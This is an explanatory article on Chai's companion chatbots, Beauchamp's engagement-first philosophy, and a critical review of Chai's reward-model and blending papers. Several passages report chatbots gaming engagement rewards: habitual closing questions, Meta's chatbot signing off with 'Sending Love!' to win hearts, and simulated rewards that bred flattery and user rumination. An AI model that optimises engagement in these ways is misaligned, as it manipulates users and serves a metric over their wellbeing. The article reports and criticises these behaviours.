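# Chai Research's engagement-trained chatbots and William Beauchamp's product philosophy

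## What is Chai, and what does William Beauchamp think a chatbot is for?

Chai is a phone app for texting with AI characters. Users create many of the characters, giving each one a name, a picture and a written description, and then share them. Chai Research, which now calls itself CHAI AI, launched the app in 2021 and has its office in Palo Alto, California. Products like this are called companion chatbots. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) distinguishes them from general assistants, whose job is done once they have answered, because companions offer a lasting character and a relationship that continues between conversations.

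Chai Research has published papers on how it trains and chooses its AI models to increase engagement, meaning how much people use a chatbot. It measures this by behaviour such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. William Beauchamp, the founder and chief executive, publicly defends this goal.

He did so at length on two podcasts in 2025, and neither was neutral. Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, from January, is an episode of a friendly industry podcast for AI engineers. The hosts recorded it in Chai's office and ended with a recruiting pitch, though they did press him on some engineering points. MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), an episode of Machine Learning Street Talk from May, was paid for by Chai, which wanted to hire engineers. Some listeners felt that the sponsorship wasn't clear enough, and the host added a disclaimer calling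 the episode "essentially a sponsored advert". The host had pushed for more discussion of "potential negatives", and "some of it got edited out". The host thought this was fair and found Beauchamp's openness refreshing, but the episode is still the company's best case for itself.

### How a character produces a reply

A language model is a program that predicts which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and it can write whole replies by predicting repeatedly. Beauchamp compares it to the physics engine in a game where the player builds a bridge, drops a car on it and watches what happens. The model continues whatever text it is given in a plausible way, which suits stories and role-play.

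The description that a user writes for a character is a prompt, which is text given to the model before the conversation to steer its output. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) and so changes how it writes in every conversation.

A reward model is a second model that scores replies. In the simplest version, as Beauchamp described it to Latent Space, Chai takes about 50 million past messages, notes which ones users answered, and trains a model to predict whether a user will answer. Chai's system then drafts several replies, 16 in his example, and sends the one that scores best. Because the reward model needs complete drafts to compare, a reply on Chai appears all at once, while ChatGPT's appears word by word. Chai first published a version of this method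 in 2023.

The company can check whether a change has helped by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares what the two groups do. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups probably comes from the change. The usual measure is retention, the share of new users who are active on a given day after joining, commonly day 30. Beauchamp calls a 30-day retention test "A-B testing 101" but also far too slow, and says Chai now gets a usable signal from users' ratings in about three hours.

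### From trading to a therapist bot

Beauchamp comes from London and graduated in economics from Cambridge in 2012. He had made roughly $100,000 at poker, and while his friends joined trading firms, he taught himself to program and traded his own money, using machine learning to predict asset prices. Friends joined him, and the venture became a firm, which is called Seamless Capital in an earlier sponsored episode of MLST. By his account, it had about 15 people and was making about five million pounds a year when he turned 30 and concluded that it would never have much effect on the world.

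Beauchamp drew on his background in finance and expected AI to develop as financial markets had, with no one firm owning all the data and the best algorithms, and each specialising in its own kind of trade. He thought small teams would build AIs for particular purposes on a shared platform, much as anyone can post to YouTube or edit Wikipedia. He also thought that machine learning tends to level off at around human performance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, as he understood them, instead saw AI as a single thing, intelligence, which would go to whoever had the most data, computing power and researchers.

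In January 2025 Beauchamp was still telling Latent Space that "everything's an S-curve". Chai has since abandoned that forecast, though the platform based on it has lasted. On its news page, the company now reports a tenfold increase in the computing power it puts into further training of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and concludes that "the scaling laws for AI do not plateau".

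Beauchamp and his sister began building the first version of that platform in Cambridge in 2020. It was for programmers, and anyone could submit a short program that took in text and returned text. Beauchamp's own first bot fetched popular stories from Reddit and let people chat about them. Another suggested dishes based on what was in the fridge. He kept adding bots in the evenings after work, including ones for dad jokes, pub quizzes and fun facts, but found no demand for any of them. The programmers he knew thought chatbots were lame and wouldn't build on the platform either.

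Then he suggested that his sister, who was finishing college, learn Python by writing a bot. She made a therapist bot. The next day he looked at the app's statistics and found that 20 active users had spent an average of 20 minutes on it, talking to the therapist.

Beauchamp's explanation was that the other bots competed with things that already worked. Twitter is a more enjoyable way to get news, and the New York Times has good recipes, so chatting with a bot adds little. He decided that AI was ten times better at conversation that is "not intrinsically informative". An AI answers at once, even at three in the morning. You can say anything to it without being judged, and it compliments you more readily than most people do. He stopped using Google as a model for the product and turned to Instagram, which he thinks people open to see faces and to feel part of somebody else's life.

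Twenty people on one day is very little evidence, and Beauchamp was telling the story about four years later. A recipe bot that works well finishes its job in a minute or two, whereas a conversation with a therapist bot has no natural end, so the therapist bot would get more minutes of use even if both served their users equally well. Beauchamp also says that nobody used the recipe bot at all, so the comparison doesn't rest on minutes alone. But the 20 minutes caught his attention, and he has continued to cite long sessions as a sign that Chai gives people something they want. He also believes that the app does people good, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

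### Beauchamp's rules for the product

He next tried a Kanye West bot and looked for other personalities that teenagers might like, but again nobody cared. So he let users create the bots themselves. They supplied the prompt, image and name, and Chai ran the bots on GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters. Users made playground bullies to argue with, a category he says he would never have guessed, and a range of romantic characters that he hadn't known existed.

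"At Chai, we start with the consumer", Beauchamp told Latent Space, contrasting this with engineers who have impressive technology and go looking for a buyer. Asked about voice and images, he said the users' biggest problem was that "middle-aged men in Silicon Valley" were making all the AI, and that users should be making it. He estimated that Chai had done about 1% of what it could to let them do so, because a character was only a prompt, a picture and a name on top of the company's system. He wants users to be able to train the models themselves one day. In early 2025, users could decide who a character was, but the scoring of drafts still helped to decide what it said next. Outside developers could submit whole models through a separate platform, Chaiverse.

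He also trusts users' choices over expert benchmarks, the standard tests AI companies use to compare their models. "The humans know what they want," he says. In his view, a benchmark is an indirect snapshot of the real problem, and someone has to invent a new one once models score near the top, whereas asking people which of two replies is better keeps working.

Beauchamp acknowledges one weakness in this. He says he could make any language model 20% funnier by training it to swear, and he asks whether that would be an improvement or only a superficial effect. His remedy is more and better feedback, plus a specific test when a problem needs one. He says a safety test was no longer needed after about a month.

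A host also objected that one ranking for everybody lumps together people who come for role-play, for something like therapy and for sexual content. Beauchamp replied that people's preferences are "pretty correlated", so optimising for the whole population works very well. That seems plausible for the examples he gave, which were about what people find funny or entertaining. But Chai began with a therapist bot, and it's much less obvious that a lonely person confiding in one wants the same replies as someone picking a fight with a playground bully bot.

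"Users' choices" is also a loose phrase. It can mean a vote between two replies, an answer typed to a character, an hour and a half spent on the app or a return visit a month later. Of these, only the vote is an explicit judgement. Beauchamp argues that the rest are judgements too, because a bored user can switch to a rival app the same day, so those who stay must be getting the better experience. Staying is decent evidence that users prefer Chai to its competitors, but it leaves open whether they are glad of the time they spend on any of these apps.

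### The voice test

Beauchamp's handling of voice shows how he applies these ideas. He was very excited about letting characters speak and wanted Chai to be first. The team spent three months working on the delay before a character spoke, the cost, the sound quality and the controls. By his account, Chai released voice at least nine months before Character.AI, its best-known rival.

Then they ran an A/B test and none of the metrics changed. He assumed there was a bug, but the team spent about a week looking and found none. The usage data showed that only 10 to 15% of users ever pressed the button, and those who did used voice for 10 to 15% of their time. Voice therefore accounted for only 1 to 2% of all use, too little to affect retention, engagement or revenue however good it was. Chai removed the feature. When a host suggested that the voices might not have been good enough, Beauchamp said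 that they were very good, but a convenience, like an audiobook. He now wants features that matter to most people for most of the time they spend on the app.

He deserves some credit for dropping a project he liked and had paid for. But he gave no sample size or margin of error, so "no change" may have been a small gain. An average over all users would also barely show whether a few of them had come to rely on voice.

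### Users, money and the statements of 2026

In January 2025 the hosts of Latent Space said Chai had 1.4 million daily users and over $22 million in revenue, and Beauchamp agreed. He said a typical session lasted 90 minutes, with about 150 messages sent, or one every 36 seconds. He compared this with 70 minutes for TikTok. The comparison is rough because he didn't define a session, and 70 minutes sounds more like a day's use of TikTok than one sitting.

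Later that year, Chai AI's *CHAI SECURES INVESTMENT* reported two million daily users, $40 million in annualised revenue (current income projected over a full year) and a total of more than $55 million raised. It listed the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave among the investors. In a July 2026 press release, Chai AI (2026) reported revenue of over $100 million a year, a team of around 15 and "millions" of daily users.

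These figures all come from the company and don't fit together perfectly, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, though there is little doubt that Chai grew. Beauchamp said the number of users tripled during 2024, which would mean fewer than half a million daily users at the start of that year. But according to the funding announcement, daily users had risen from 800,000 to two million since January 2024. The 800,000 figure may come from a later month than January.

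The cause of Chai's growth is less clear than the company claims. Chai AI writes on its *Applied Research* page that "All of our growth is driven by better AI", but Beauchamp gave several reasons. He credited better models, and said that users began to rate Chai above Character.AI from about October 2024. He also suspected that Character.AI had cut its advertising after its founders left, which gave other apps room to grow. Chai had also hired a former head of growth from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and was spending $40,000 a day on finding new users. Over a year that comes to $14.6 million, about two-thirds of the revenue figure he had just agreed to. He reckoned that the advertising had raised Chai's growth from doubling each year to tripling.

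Long conversations are also expensive, because every reply uses computing power. Beauchamp learned this early, when Character.AI raised hundreds of millions of dollars and Chai's users began to complain that its small model was stupid by comparison. He has judged AI by performance per dollar ever since, and Chai AI describes a Reuters interview with him as being about "sustainable compute economics and the user experience". Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, and PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) connects the filing with computing costs that rise with every conversation. So more engagement is good business for a company like Chai only if income grows faster than computing costs.

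Beauchamp has described Chai's aims more broadly since the podcasts. In the July 2026 release, issued while Apple was reviewing the app for its App Store, he said the company aimed "to delight our customers" and to protect the "long-term wellbeing" of customers and the community. He described moderation of what users create, staff who try to get past the live app's safeguards, and a new "AI governance system" with more human oversight, which the team had worked from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. on a Saturday to finish. Chai AI issued the release, though it is written as an interview by an outsider with an "exclusive look". It includes no measurement of anyone's wellbeing and still describes Chai as "designed to be the most engaging social AI".

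## How did Chai train a chatbot to keep people talking?

Chai first published its method in March 2023, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a system that learned from users' behaviour which replies to send them. Beauchamp is one of the authors, and the others came from Chai, his trading firm or a Cambridge University laboratory, so the company was largely testing its own product. The paper reports that the system raised 30-day retention by more than 30%. It mostly measures success by conversation length, though, and its own 30-day experiment gives good reason to doubt that measure.

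### Four drafts, one reply

The system starts from GPT-J, the model Chai had been using to run users' characters. Irvine and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on novels and other literature. They found that training on standard conversation transcripts made the replies bland.

They then built a reward model from GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score estimating how likely a reply is to engage the user, given the recent conversation. Most experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J.

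GPT-J generates four replies to each message, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The app then sends the reply that the reward model scores highest. This method is called best-of-N selection.

Selection leaves GPT-J unchanged, so users only see replies that it could already have written. Training a language model to score well can change its replies much more. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on simulated users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. One form of direct training lengthened the chatbot's replies from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little. Irvine and colleagues saw selection as a quick first step towards direct training.

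### A different target from InstructGPT's

They took the outline of their method from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired 40 contractors, had them rank alternative outputs, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. OpenAI's researchers wanted InstructGPT to be helpful (help users with their tasks), honest (not make things up or mislead) and harmless (cause no physical, psychological or social harm).

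Chai kept the idea of a reward model but optimised it only for engagement. On the download page for its *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*, the company writes that it trained the model only on what users did in the app and did not optimise it for "harmfulness, truthfulness and helpfulness".

In a technical blog post, Chai Research argues that paid raters would be expensive and unreliable, because it's harder to tell whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate. That seems right, since a rater reading someone else's chat can't easily tell whether that person is enjoying it.

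Users also supplied far more data than contractors could. The company counted over 70 million chatbot replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. By comparison, InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. But Chai's system had nobody in the contractor's role to object to a false or cruel reply that the user was happy to answer.

### Turning behaviour into labels

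For each of the 50 million chatbot replies in their data, Irvine and colleagues had the preceding conversation and a record of what the user did next. They marked replies as good or bad using pseudo-labels, which are labels inferred from behaviour rather than explicit judgements. They also used the term for star ratings, even though those are explicit judgements.

Their main label counts a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. Suppose a conversation has six replies and K is 2. The user sent two messages after reply 4, so replies 1 to 4 count as engaging. Only one message followed reply 5 and none followed reply 6, so those two do not.

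In general, reply *i* in a conversation of *T* replies is labelled engaging when *i* ≤ *T* − K. The paper's printed formula mistakenly labels reply *T* − K + 1 (reply 5 in this example) as both engaging and unengaging, but its explanation in words makes the intended rule clear.

Under another label, a reply is good if the user did not press the button that makes the chatbot try again. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the researchers labeled a reply good if its rating reached a chosen threshold.

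The behavioural labels are guesses, and some will be wrong. People often stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as their bus arriving. Free users could send only 70 messages a day, and the researchers found a spike in conversations that stopped at exactly that length, so some replies may have got a bad label because the user ran out of messages. A bad reply can also get a good label. If a character insults a user who angrily replies twice, the insult counts as engaging. That may be correct for some Chai users, who build bullies to argue with, but the label would be the same for a user who was hurt.

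### Measuring the length of a conversation

The researchers' usual measure of success was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of user messages per conversation:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C \in D} |C|$$

Here *D* is a set of conversations, |*D*| is the number of conversations in it, and |*C*| is the number of exchanges (a user message and a reply) in conversation *C*. Three conversations with 4, 6 and 20 exchanges have an MCL of 10.

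A few very long conversations skew this average on Chai. On 25 October 2022 the app had 531,044 conversations. Half of them had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 1.2% alone must add at least ten messages to the average, which is at least as many as the median conversation contains.

Irvine and colleagues therefore left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. This made the average steadier but excluded the heaviest use. A conversation that grew from 90 messages to 110 would drop out of the calculation and could lower the MCL.

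Most of Chai's A/B tests included both new and existing users and compared mean conversation length (MCL) with and without a reward model for 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. Chai reports percentage changes within each test because the app and its users kept changing between tests.

### What made conversations longer

More training data helped the most. As the researchers increased it from 62,000 examples to 24 million, the gain in MCL from using a reward model rose to about 50%. They estimated that each tenfold increase in data added 11.4 percentage points. But about 14 points of the improvement came from a change they made at eight million examples, when they began showing the reward model the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges.

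Making the reward model bigger mattered less. A model with 124 million parameters raised mean conversation length by 28%, and one with 774 million raised it by 33%. Increasing the size to 1.5 billion brought no further gain.

Having more drafts to choose from also lengthened conversations. Compared with four drafts, eight raised MCL by 6.9% and 16 by 13.6%. But each draft takes computing power, and slower replies shortened conversations. When the researchers deliberately delayed replies by one second, MCL fell by 3%. A two-second delay cut it by 6.1%, which would cancel most of the gain from using eight drafts instead of four. They stayed with four. Chai Research writes that 32 would have been too slow even to test.

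Reward models trained on star ratings did poorly. One trained to predict ratings of at least two stars raised MCL by 8.7%, and one trained on at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. Predicting four stars raised it by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Users had given four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a four-star rating did little to distinguish very good replies from ordinary ones. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding excellent ones.

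That's plausible, but they judged the star ratings only by conversation length. Ratings are the only label in which users said directly what they thought of a reply, so it would have been useful to know whether the ratings brought people back.

### Long conversations and return visits came apart

The researchers checked this for the two behavioural labels. They assigned new users to four groups for 30 days. One group had no reward model, and the other three had reward models trained on whether the conversation continued, whether the user did not regenerate the reply, or both. Their design for retention tests called for at least 10,000 users per group. The table shows the change relative to the group with no reward model.

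| Label used for training | MCL | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| Reply not regenerated | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Training on "continues" lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. The rise in retention was twice as large with training on "not regenerated", which barely lengthened conversations. If the aim was to still have users a month later, choosing between those two models by MCL would have meant picking the wrong one.

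The changes are relative, and Irvine and colleagues don't publish the retention rates behind them. If 10 of every 100 new users had stayed without a reward model, a 30% rise would mean 13 stayed. The margins for "not regenerated" and "both" overlap, so it isn't clear that the combined label was better. The 12.6-point gap between "continues" and "not regenerated" is more convincing, though it comes from a single test.

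Part of the explanation may be that users press the regenerate button in response to one reply, whereas they leave conversations for many reasons. But the share of replies that users regenerated fell by about 8% in all three groups, including the one whose reward model wasn't trained on regeneration, so the drop can't explain why retention differed. Presumably something else about the replies changed, but the published measurements don't show what.

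MCL and retention can also diverge because MCL is an average over conversations and ignores how many each person has. Someone who sends 60 messages in one conversation and never comes back raises MCL more than someone who has a 15-message conversation every day, even though the daily user sends 450 messages in a month.

Something that prolongs a conversation does not necessarily bring users back the next month. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined heavy users' chat logs and found that a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot predicted that the conversation would last more than twice as long. This finding is a correlation and covers only the rest of that conversation.

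Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an example of the same gap at Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart from the user. New users who gave hearts more often on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. But people often gave a heart to close a conversation, and when the researchers pushed too hard for hearts, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" A user who says a warm goodbye may be satisfied and come back later, but Chai's "continues" label would mark that goodbye as a failure.

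Training directly on retention is difficult because, as Han and colleagues warn, long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from a reply than immediate reactions are. When Zhu and colleagues used predicted return visits to choose between replies, the candidates all scored nearly the same. The median advantage of the chosen reply was 0.010, against 0.140 when they scored replies on a mixture of 26 behaviours. A decision to come back next month depends on many replies and on much else in a person's life, so a single reply carries very little information about it.

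A company therefore needs a signal closer to the reply, but relying on a single one can easily mislead it. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, rewarding longer user messages produced more distress and rumination and slightly lower predicted retention. Rewarding users' agreement achieved nearly all of the mixture's gain in predicted retention but encouraged flattery and shorter messages from users. So Chai's combined label was a sensible improvement on either half alone, though there is little evidence that it beat "not regenerated".

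Meta's later system for its own AI characters relied on paid raters, which Chai had rejected. Meta's researchers also predicted whether a user would continue, in their case within ten minutes, but found such signals noisy even after extensive filtering (*CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). They made trained annotators' preferences the main reward and used the "continue" prediction to help select training examples. They report how regularly people used the characters separately from how much they used them, so a drop in either measure is visible even if the other rises.

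### Errors and omissions

In Irvine and colleagues' own test, the chatbot version that raised retention by 30% raised mean conversation length (MCL) by only 16.8%. This contradicts their abstract, which attributes a rise of over 30% in retention to an MCL gain of up to 70%.

The source of the 70% is unclear too. The largest total gain stated elsewhere in the paper is 54%, and about 17 points of that came from switching to Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. The 70% probably comes from the test with 16 drafts, which is plotted on a chart whose scale runs up to 70%. Compounding the 13.6% gain from extra drafts with the 51% gain reported for one four-draft version would give 71%. If so, the abstract pairs the conversation length of a version that Chai considered too slow and expensive with the retention of a different version.

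The paper was also posted unfinished. It gives the benefit of setting K to 2 as "X%" and the margin of error for 16 drafts as "±X%". One table appears twice, and a reminder to add a line of discussion is still in the text. On its blog, Chai Research calls the effect of changing K very marginal, so the missing benefit figure was probably small.

The authors also made a mathematical mistake. They found that the gain in retention grew in proportion to the logarithm of time, and concluded that the number of remaining users declines exponentially. Under exponential decline, the gain would grow at least in proportion to time. A logarithmic pattern fits a power law better, in which users leave quickly at first and then more and more slowly. None of this undermines the day-30 percentages, which rest on random assignment and not on the curve, but it suggests that nobody checked the text very carefully.

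The authors describe Chai as having "millions of daily users", which is hard to reconcile with their own count of 531,044 conversations on a day five months earlier. Chai Research later reported 600,000 to 800,000 daily users and four million monthly users for February 2024 in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so the authors may have meant monthly users.

Chai released the anonymised conversations and labels for other researchers to build on, which was useful and unusually open for a company. But people tell a therapist bot things that could identify them even without a name, and Irvine and colleagues neither explain how they anonymised the text nor discuss consent. On the same FAQ page, Chai promises not to share users' data publicly without their clear consent in the app.

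The researchers assumed that people who enjoy a chatbot will talk for longer and come back, so they measured how long users talked and whether they returned. They didn't measure wellbeing. Apart from collecting star ratings on individual replies, they don't report asking users whether they had enjoyed their time on the app or were glad to have spent it there.

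## Why did Chai mix several models, and how does it choose models now?

Choosing the best of four drafts only helps if at least one is good, and a small model limits how good the drafts can be. A bigger model would have cost Chai more for every message. In January 2024 the company published a cheaper method, called blending, in *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Blending uses several small models and picks one at random to write each reply. Beauchamp is again a co-author, and the team again ran the test on Chai's own app.

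### How blending works

Each time the user sends a message, the system picks one of its *N* models, each with the same probability. That model reads the conversation so far, including replies that other models wrote, and writes the next reply.

The probability that the blend gives a particular reply is therefore the average of the models' own probabilities:

$$P(r_k \mid h_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(r_k \mid h_k;\, \theta_n)$$

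Here *r*ₖ is the *k*th reply, *h*ₖ is everything in the conversation before it, and *θ*ₙ are the parameters of model *n*. If three models would make a certain joke 30%, 6% and 0% of the time, the blend makes it 12% of the time.

Researchers had often combined language models by averaging the probabilities they assign to each word. This requires access to those probabilities and usually requires the models to have the same design. Another method, LLM-Blender, has every model write a reply, ranks the replies and uses another model to merge the best ones. Chai's blending is much simpler because only one model has to run for each reply.

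Choosing a model at random for each reply mixes the models thoroughly over a conversation. With three models and nine replies, each model writes three replies on average, and all three models contribute to about 92% of such conversations. The chance that one model writes all nine replies is 1 in 6,561.

Lu and colleagues also credit the shared conversation history. If one model makes a joke and another writes the next reply, the joke is part of the text the second model continues, so the second model will tend to keep up the tone. They describe this as one model learning abilities from another, but the second model's parameters don't change, and it is only imitating the earlier text. Undesirable patterns can spread in the same way. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that their model tended to follow such patterns in the conversations it was continuing.

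Beauchamp told Latent Space, more simply, that if one model is smart and another is funny, Chai can give users both by sending half the requests to each. Lu and colleagues had hoped to improve on random choice by training a classifier to predict which model would write the most engaging next reply. A year later, Beauchamp said that such routing was "pretty expensive" and not a big source of improvement.

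### The test against GPT-3.5

The blend contained Pygmalion 6B, a Chai model with six billion parameters, and Vicuna 13B. The Chai model's file name suggests it was a Pygmalion model with further training, so the three may have been less varied than they appear. Lu and colleagues assigned separate groups of new users to each model alone, to the blend, and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which they list at 175 billion parameters.

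On day 20, the blend had higher engagement than GPT-3.5, although each small model alone had lower engagement. The blend also had the best retention. The table gives some of the summary figures, with Pygmalion as the baseline.

| Model | Initial engagement | Engagement trend | Retention trend | Compute per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion 6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Chai 6B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
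| Vicuna 13B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Blend | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 29.2 |

The initial and trend figures come from fitting a line to the logarithm of each model's engagement or retention relative to Pygmalion's. A positive trend means the model gained on Pygmalion over time. The formula for retention is now a power law, which avoids the 2023 paper's mistake about exponential decline.

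The sizes of these numbers can't be right as they stand. In the paper's formula, the log of the engagement ratio at time *t* is the initial figure plus the trend times log *t*. For the blend on day 20, with natural logarithms, that gives about 8, which would mean nearly 3,000 times Pygmalion's engagement. The values must be on a different scale that the paper doesn't state, so only their order is much use.

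Vicuna's initial retention figure was 0.4 below Pygmalion's and the blend's was 0.2 above it, but Vicuna had the better trend. Lu and colleagues estimate that Vicuna would take about a year to catch up with the blend. Their rounded figures imply about a month with base-10 logarithms, or under a week with natural ones, unless the initial and trend figures are on different scales. So the blend's advantage in retention may have been much briefer than they suggest.

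Their measure of engagement isn't fully separate from retention either. They describe it as time spent per visiting user, but the formula divides by everyone assigned to the group, including people who had left, so a model that keeps more users will score higher even if nobody chats for longer.

### Was it cheaper and better?

The compute figures match ratios of parameter counts. Dividing by Pygmalion's six billion parameters gives 29.2 for GPT-3.5 (175 billion), 2.2 for Vicuna (13 billion) and 1.4 for the blend (an average of 8.3 billion). These figures seem to estimate the compute needed to write one draft, and they leave out the extra drafts that best-of-N selection needs. If Chai was still generating four drafts, as in 2023, the blend's figure would be 5.6 plus the reward model's compute, which is still about a fifth of what GPT-3.5 needs for one draft. All three small models also have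 to stay in memory, but their combined 25 billion parameters are only a seventh of the size given for GPT-3.5. So the blend was probably much cheaper to run.

It is harder to tell whether the blend was better than GPT-3.5, because the comparison may not have been equal. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned each small model on conversations and used a reward model to select its replies, but they report neither step for GPT-3.5. Chai had found in a 2023 experiment that selection alone could raise day-30 retention by 30%, so selection might account for much of the blend's lead. Running GPT-3.5 with the same reward model, or the blend without one, would have helped to settle this.

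The number of users is also unclear. Each group had at least 10,000 according to the text but 5,000 according to a chart caption, and the same chart's results are for day 20 in the text but day 30 in the caption. The paper reports no margins of error. If one in ten new users stayed, the margin on the retention ratio would be roughly ±12% for two groups of 5,000 and ±8% for two groups of 10,000. On its news page, Chai AI credits blending with a 30% improvement in retention but doesn't give the baseline. A gain that large would be well outside either margin, but a narrow win over GPT-3.5 might not be.

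The paper's subtitle also promises a "Cheaper, Better Alternative to Trillion-Parameters LLM", and the authors tested nothing near that size.

The most convincing result is that the blend had higher engagement than any of its component models. All of them used a reward model and ran on the same app, and the gap was large. If the value of each reply didn't depend on the others, mixing three models would give roughly their average engagement, which can't exceed that of the best model. So if the gap was real, something about the combination must have helped. Variety is the obvious explanation, and the models may also have improved each other's replies through the shared conversation history. Lu and colleagues could have separated these effects from simple averaging by giving another group of users one randomly chosen model for each whole conversation.

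### A question at the end of every message

Variety may also help with a side effect of training for engagement. An AI trained to maximise engagement starts asking a question at the end of every message, according to the description of the MLST episode with Beauchamp and the Chai engineers Tom Lu and Nischay Dhankhar. According to a machine-written summary of the episode, Chai uses blending to counter this sort of predictability. Beauchamp didn't mention the questions when he explained blending to Latent Space four months earlier, so the evidence for this account is thin.

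The habit could easily develop because people tend to answer questions. A reward model that predicts whether the user will answer would score drafts that end with a question higher, and best-of-N selection would keep sending them. Each question may work on its own, but after 50 in a row the character sounds like an interviewer.

If one of three models always ends with a question and the other two never do, blending them cuts the share of replies that end in a question to a third, and the chance of five in a row to 1 in 243. But this works only if the models have different habits. If Chai used the same reward model to choose every model's replies, all three could end up asking questions. Blending also doesn't remove the incentive to ask them. If Chai wanted fewer questions, it could penalise them directly or train the reward model to detect when a conversation has had too many.

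### Chaiverse and the three-hour test

Blending requires a supply of good models, and Chai looked for them outside the company. Beauchamp had noticed that developers were uploading hundreds of language models a day to Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. Chaiverse, which he calls a prototype, lets developers submit models for Chai to run on its own hardware and test with the app's users.

The app shows a user two possible replies from different models and asks which is better. Beauchamp borrowed this from LMSYS, the group that made Vicuna and ran a public site where people voted on chatbots' answers. Chai turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A model gains points when it wins a vote and loses them when it loses, and beating a highly rated opponent earns more. In the standard version, the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between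 their ratings:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings mean an even chance. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and 200 points means about 76%.

Beauchamp says it takes about 5,000 completions to rate a model accurately, though elsewhere in the interview he says 5,000 users. If each completion gave one independent vote, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% would be about 1.4 percentage points, or ten Elo points. That is precise enough to weed out bad models. He says the bottom 80% of submissions "totally suck", and that Chai looks for different strengths among the rest, such as vivid description or a strong personality.

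Chaiverse developers usually get a poor rating for their first model, around 1,000 or 1,100. They then try one idea after another until something works and the rating jumps. Chai had paid them more than $100,000 by early 2025, but Beauchamp found that the money mainly let them afford more computing power and didn't make them submit models more often. One 17-year-old spent a $1,000 payment on a computer for training more models.

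Faster results also let Chai's own staff test many more models. The company had once tested perhaps three a week, and sometimes struggled to manage five a month. When results took about three hours instead of 30 days, about five researchers could test at least 100 a week.

### What a quick vote can miss

Chai can evaluate a model in three hours because it measures which replies win users' votes, rather than whether users return a month later. A high Elo rating helps with retention only if the replies that win votes also bring people back. Chai's 2023 experiment gives reason to check this, because the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. In a June 2025 press release, Chai credits its training methods with improving both Elo ratings and day-30 retention. A list of models with their Elo ratings and retention results would be better evidence, and Chai must have tested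 enough models to make one.

Beauchamp's example of making a model funnier by training it to swear illustrates the difficulty. If swearing made a model win 60% of votes against its old version, it would gain about 70 Elo points. A model that won 60% because it remembered the story better would gain the same, even though users might tire of the swearing within a week and value the better memory for months. The closing question has a similar problem, since a person comparing two replies may not notice or mind a habit that becomes irritating over a whole conversation.

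LMSYS dealt with part of this through "style control", a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting. Beauchamp mentioned it but preferred his usual remedy, more and better feedback. More votes would make the Elo rating more precise, but Chai still wouldn't know whether people were voting for something superficial.

At Meta, Nie and colleagues tracked superficial features such as length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases like "I feel like...", and checked whether these were more common in the replies that raters preferred. They also filtered the pairs of replies used for training by how much they differed in length and number of emoji, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to favour longer replies or ones with more emoji. Cleaning the training data helped reduce repetitive phrases by 60% in live use. Chai could do something similar for swear words and closing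 questions, which are easy to count.

### From small models to a very large one

Chai has since moved towards larger single models. In May 2025 Chai (2025) announced a 32-billion-parameter model for social conversation, larger than the three blended models combined, and presented it as an evolution from blending. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the company was training further in 2026, has 64 times as many parameters as the blend. Chai now trains the kind of large model that its 2024 paper offered an alternative to. This suggests that size still mattered, though it doesn't show that blending was a mistake, since Chai had much less money then and could still blend large models.

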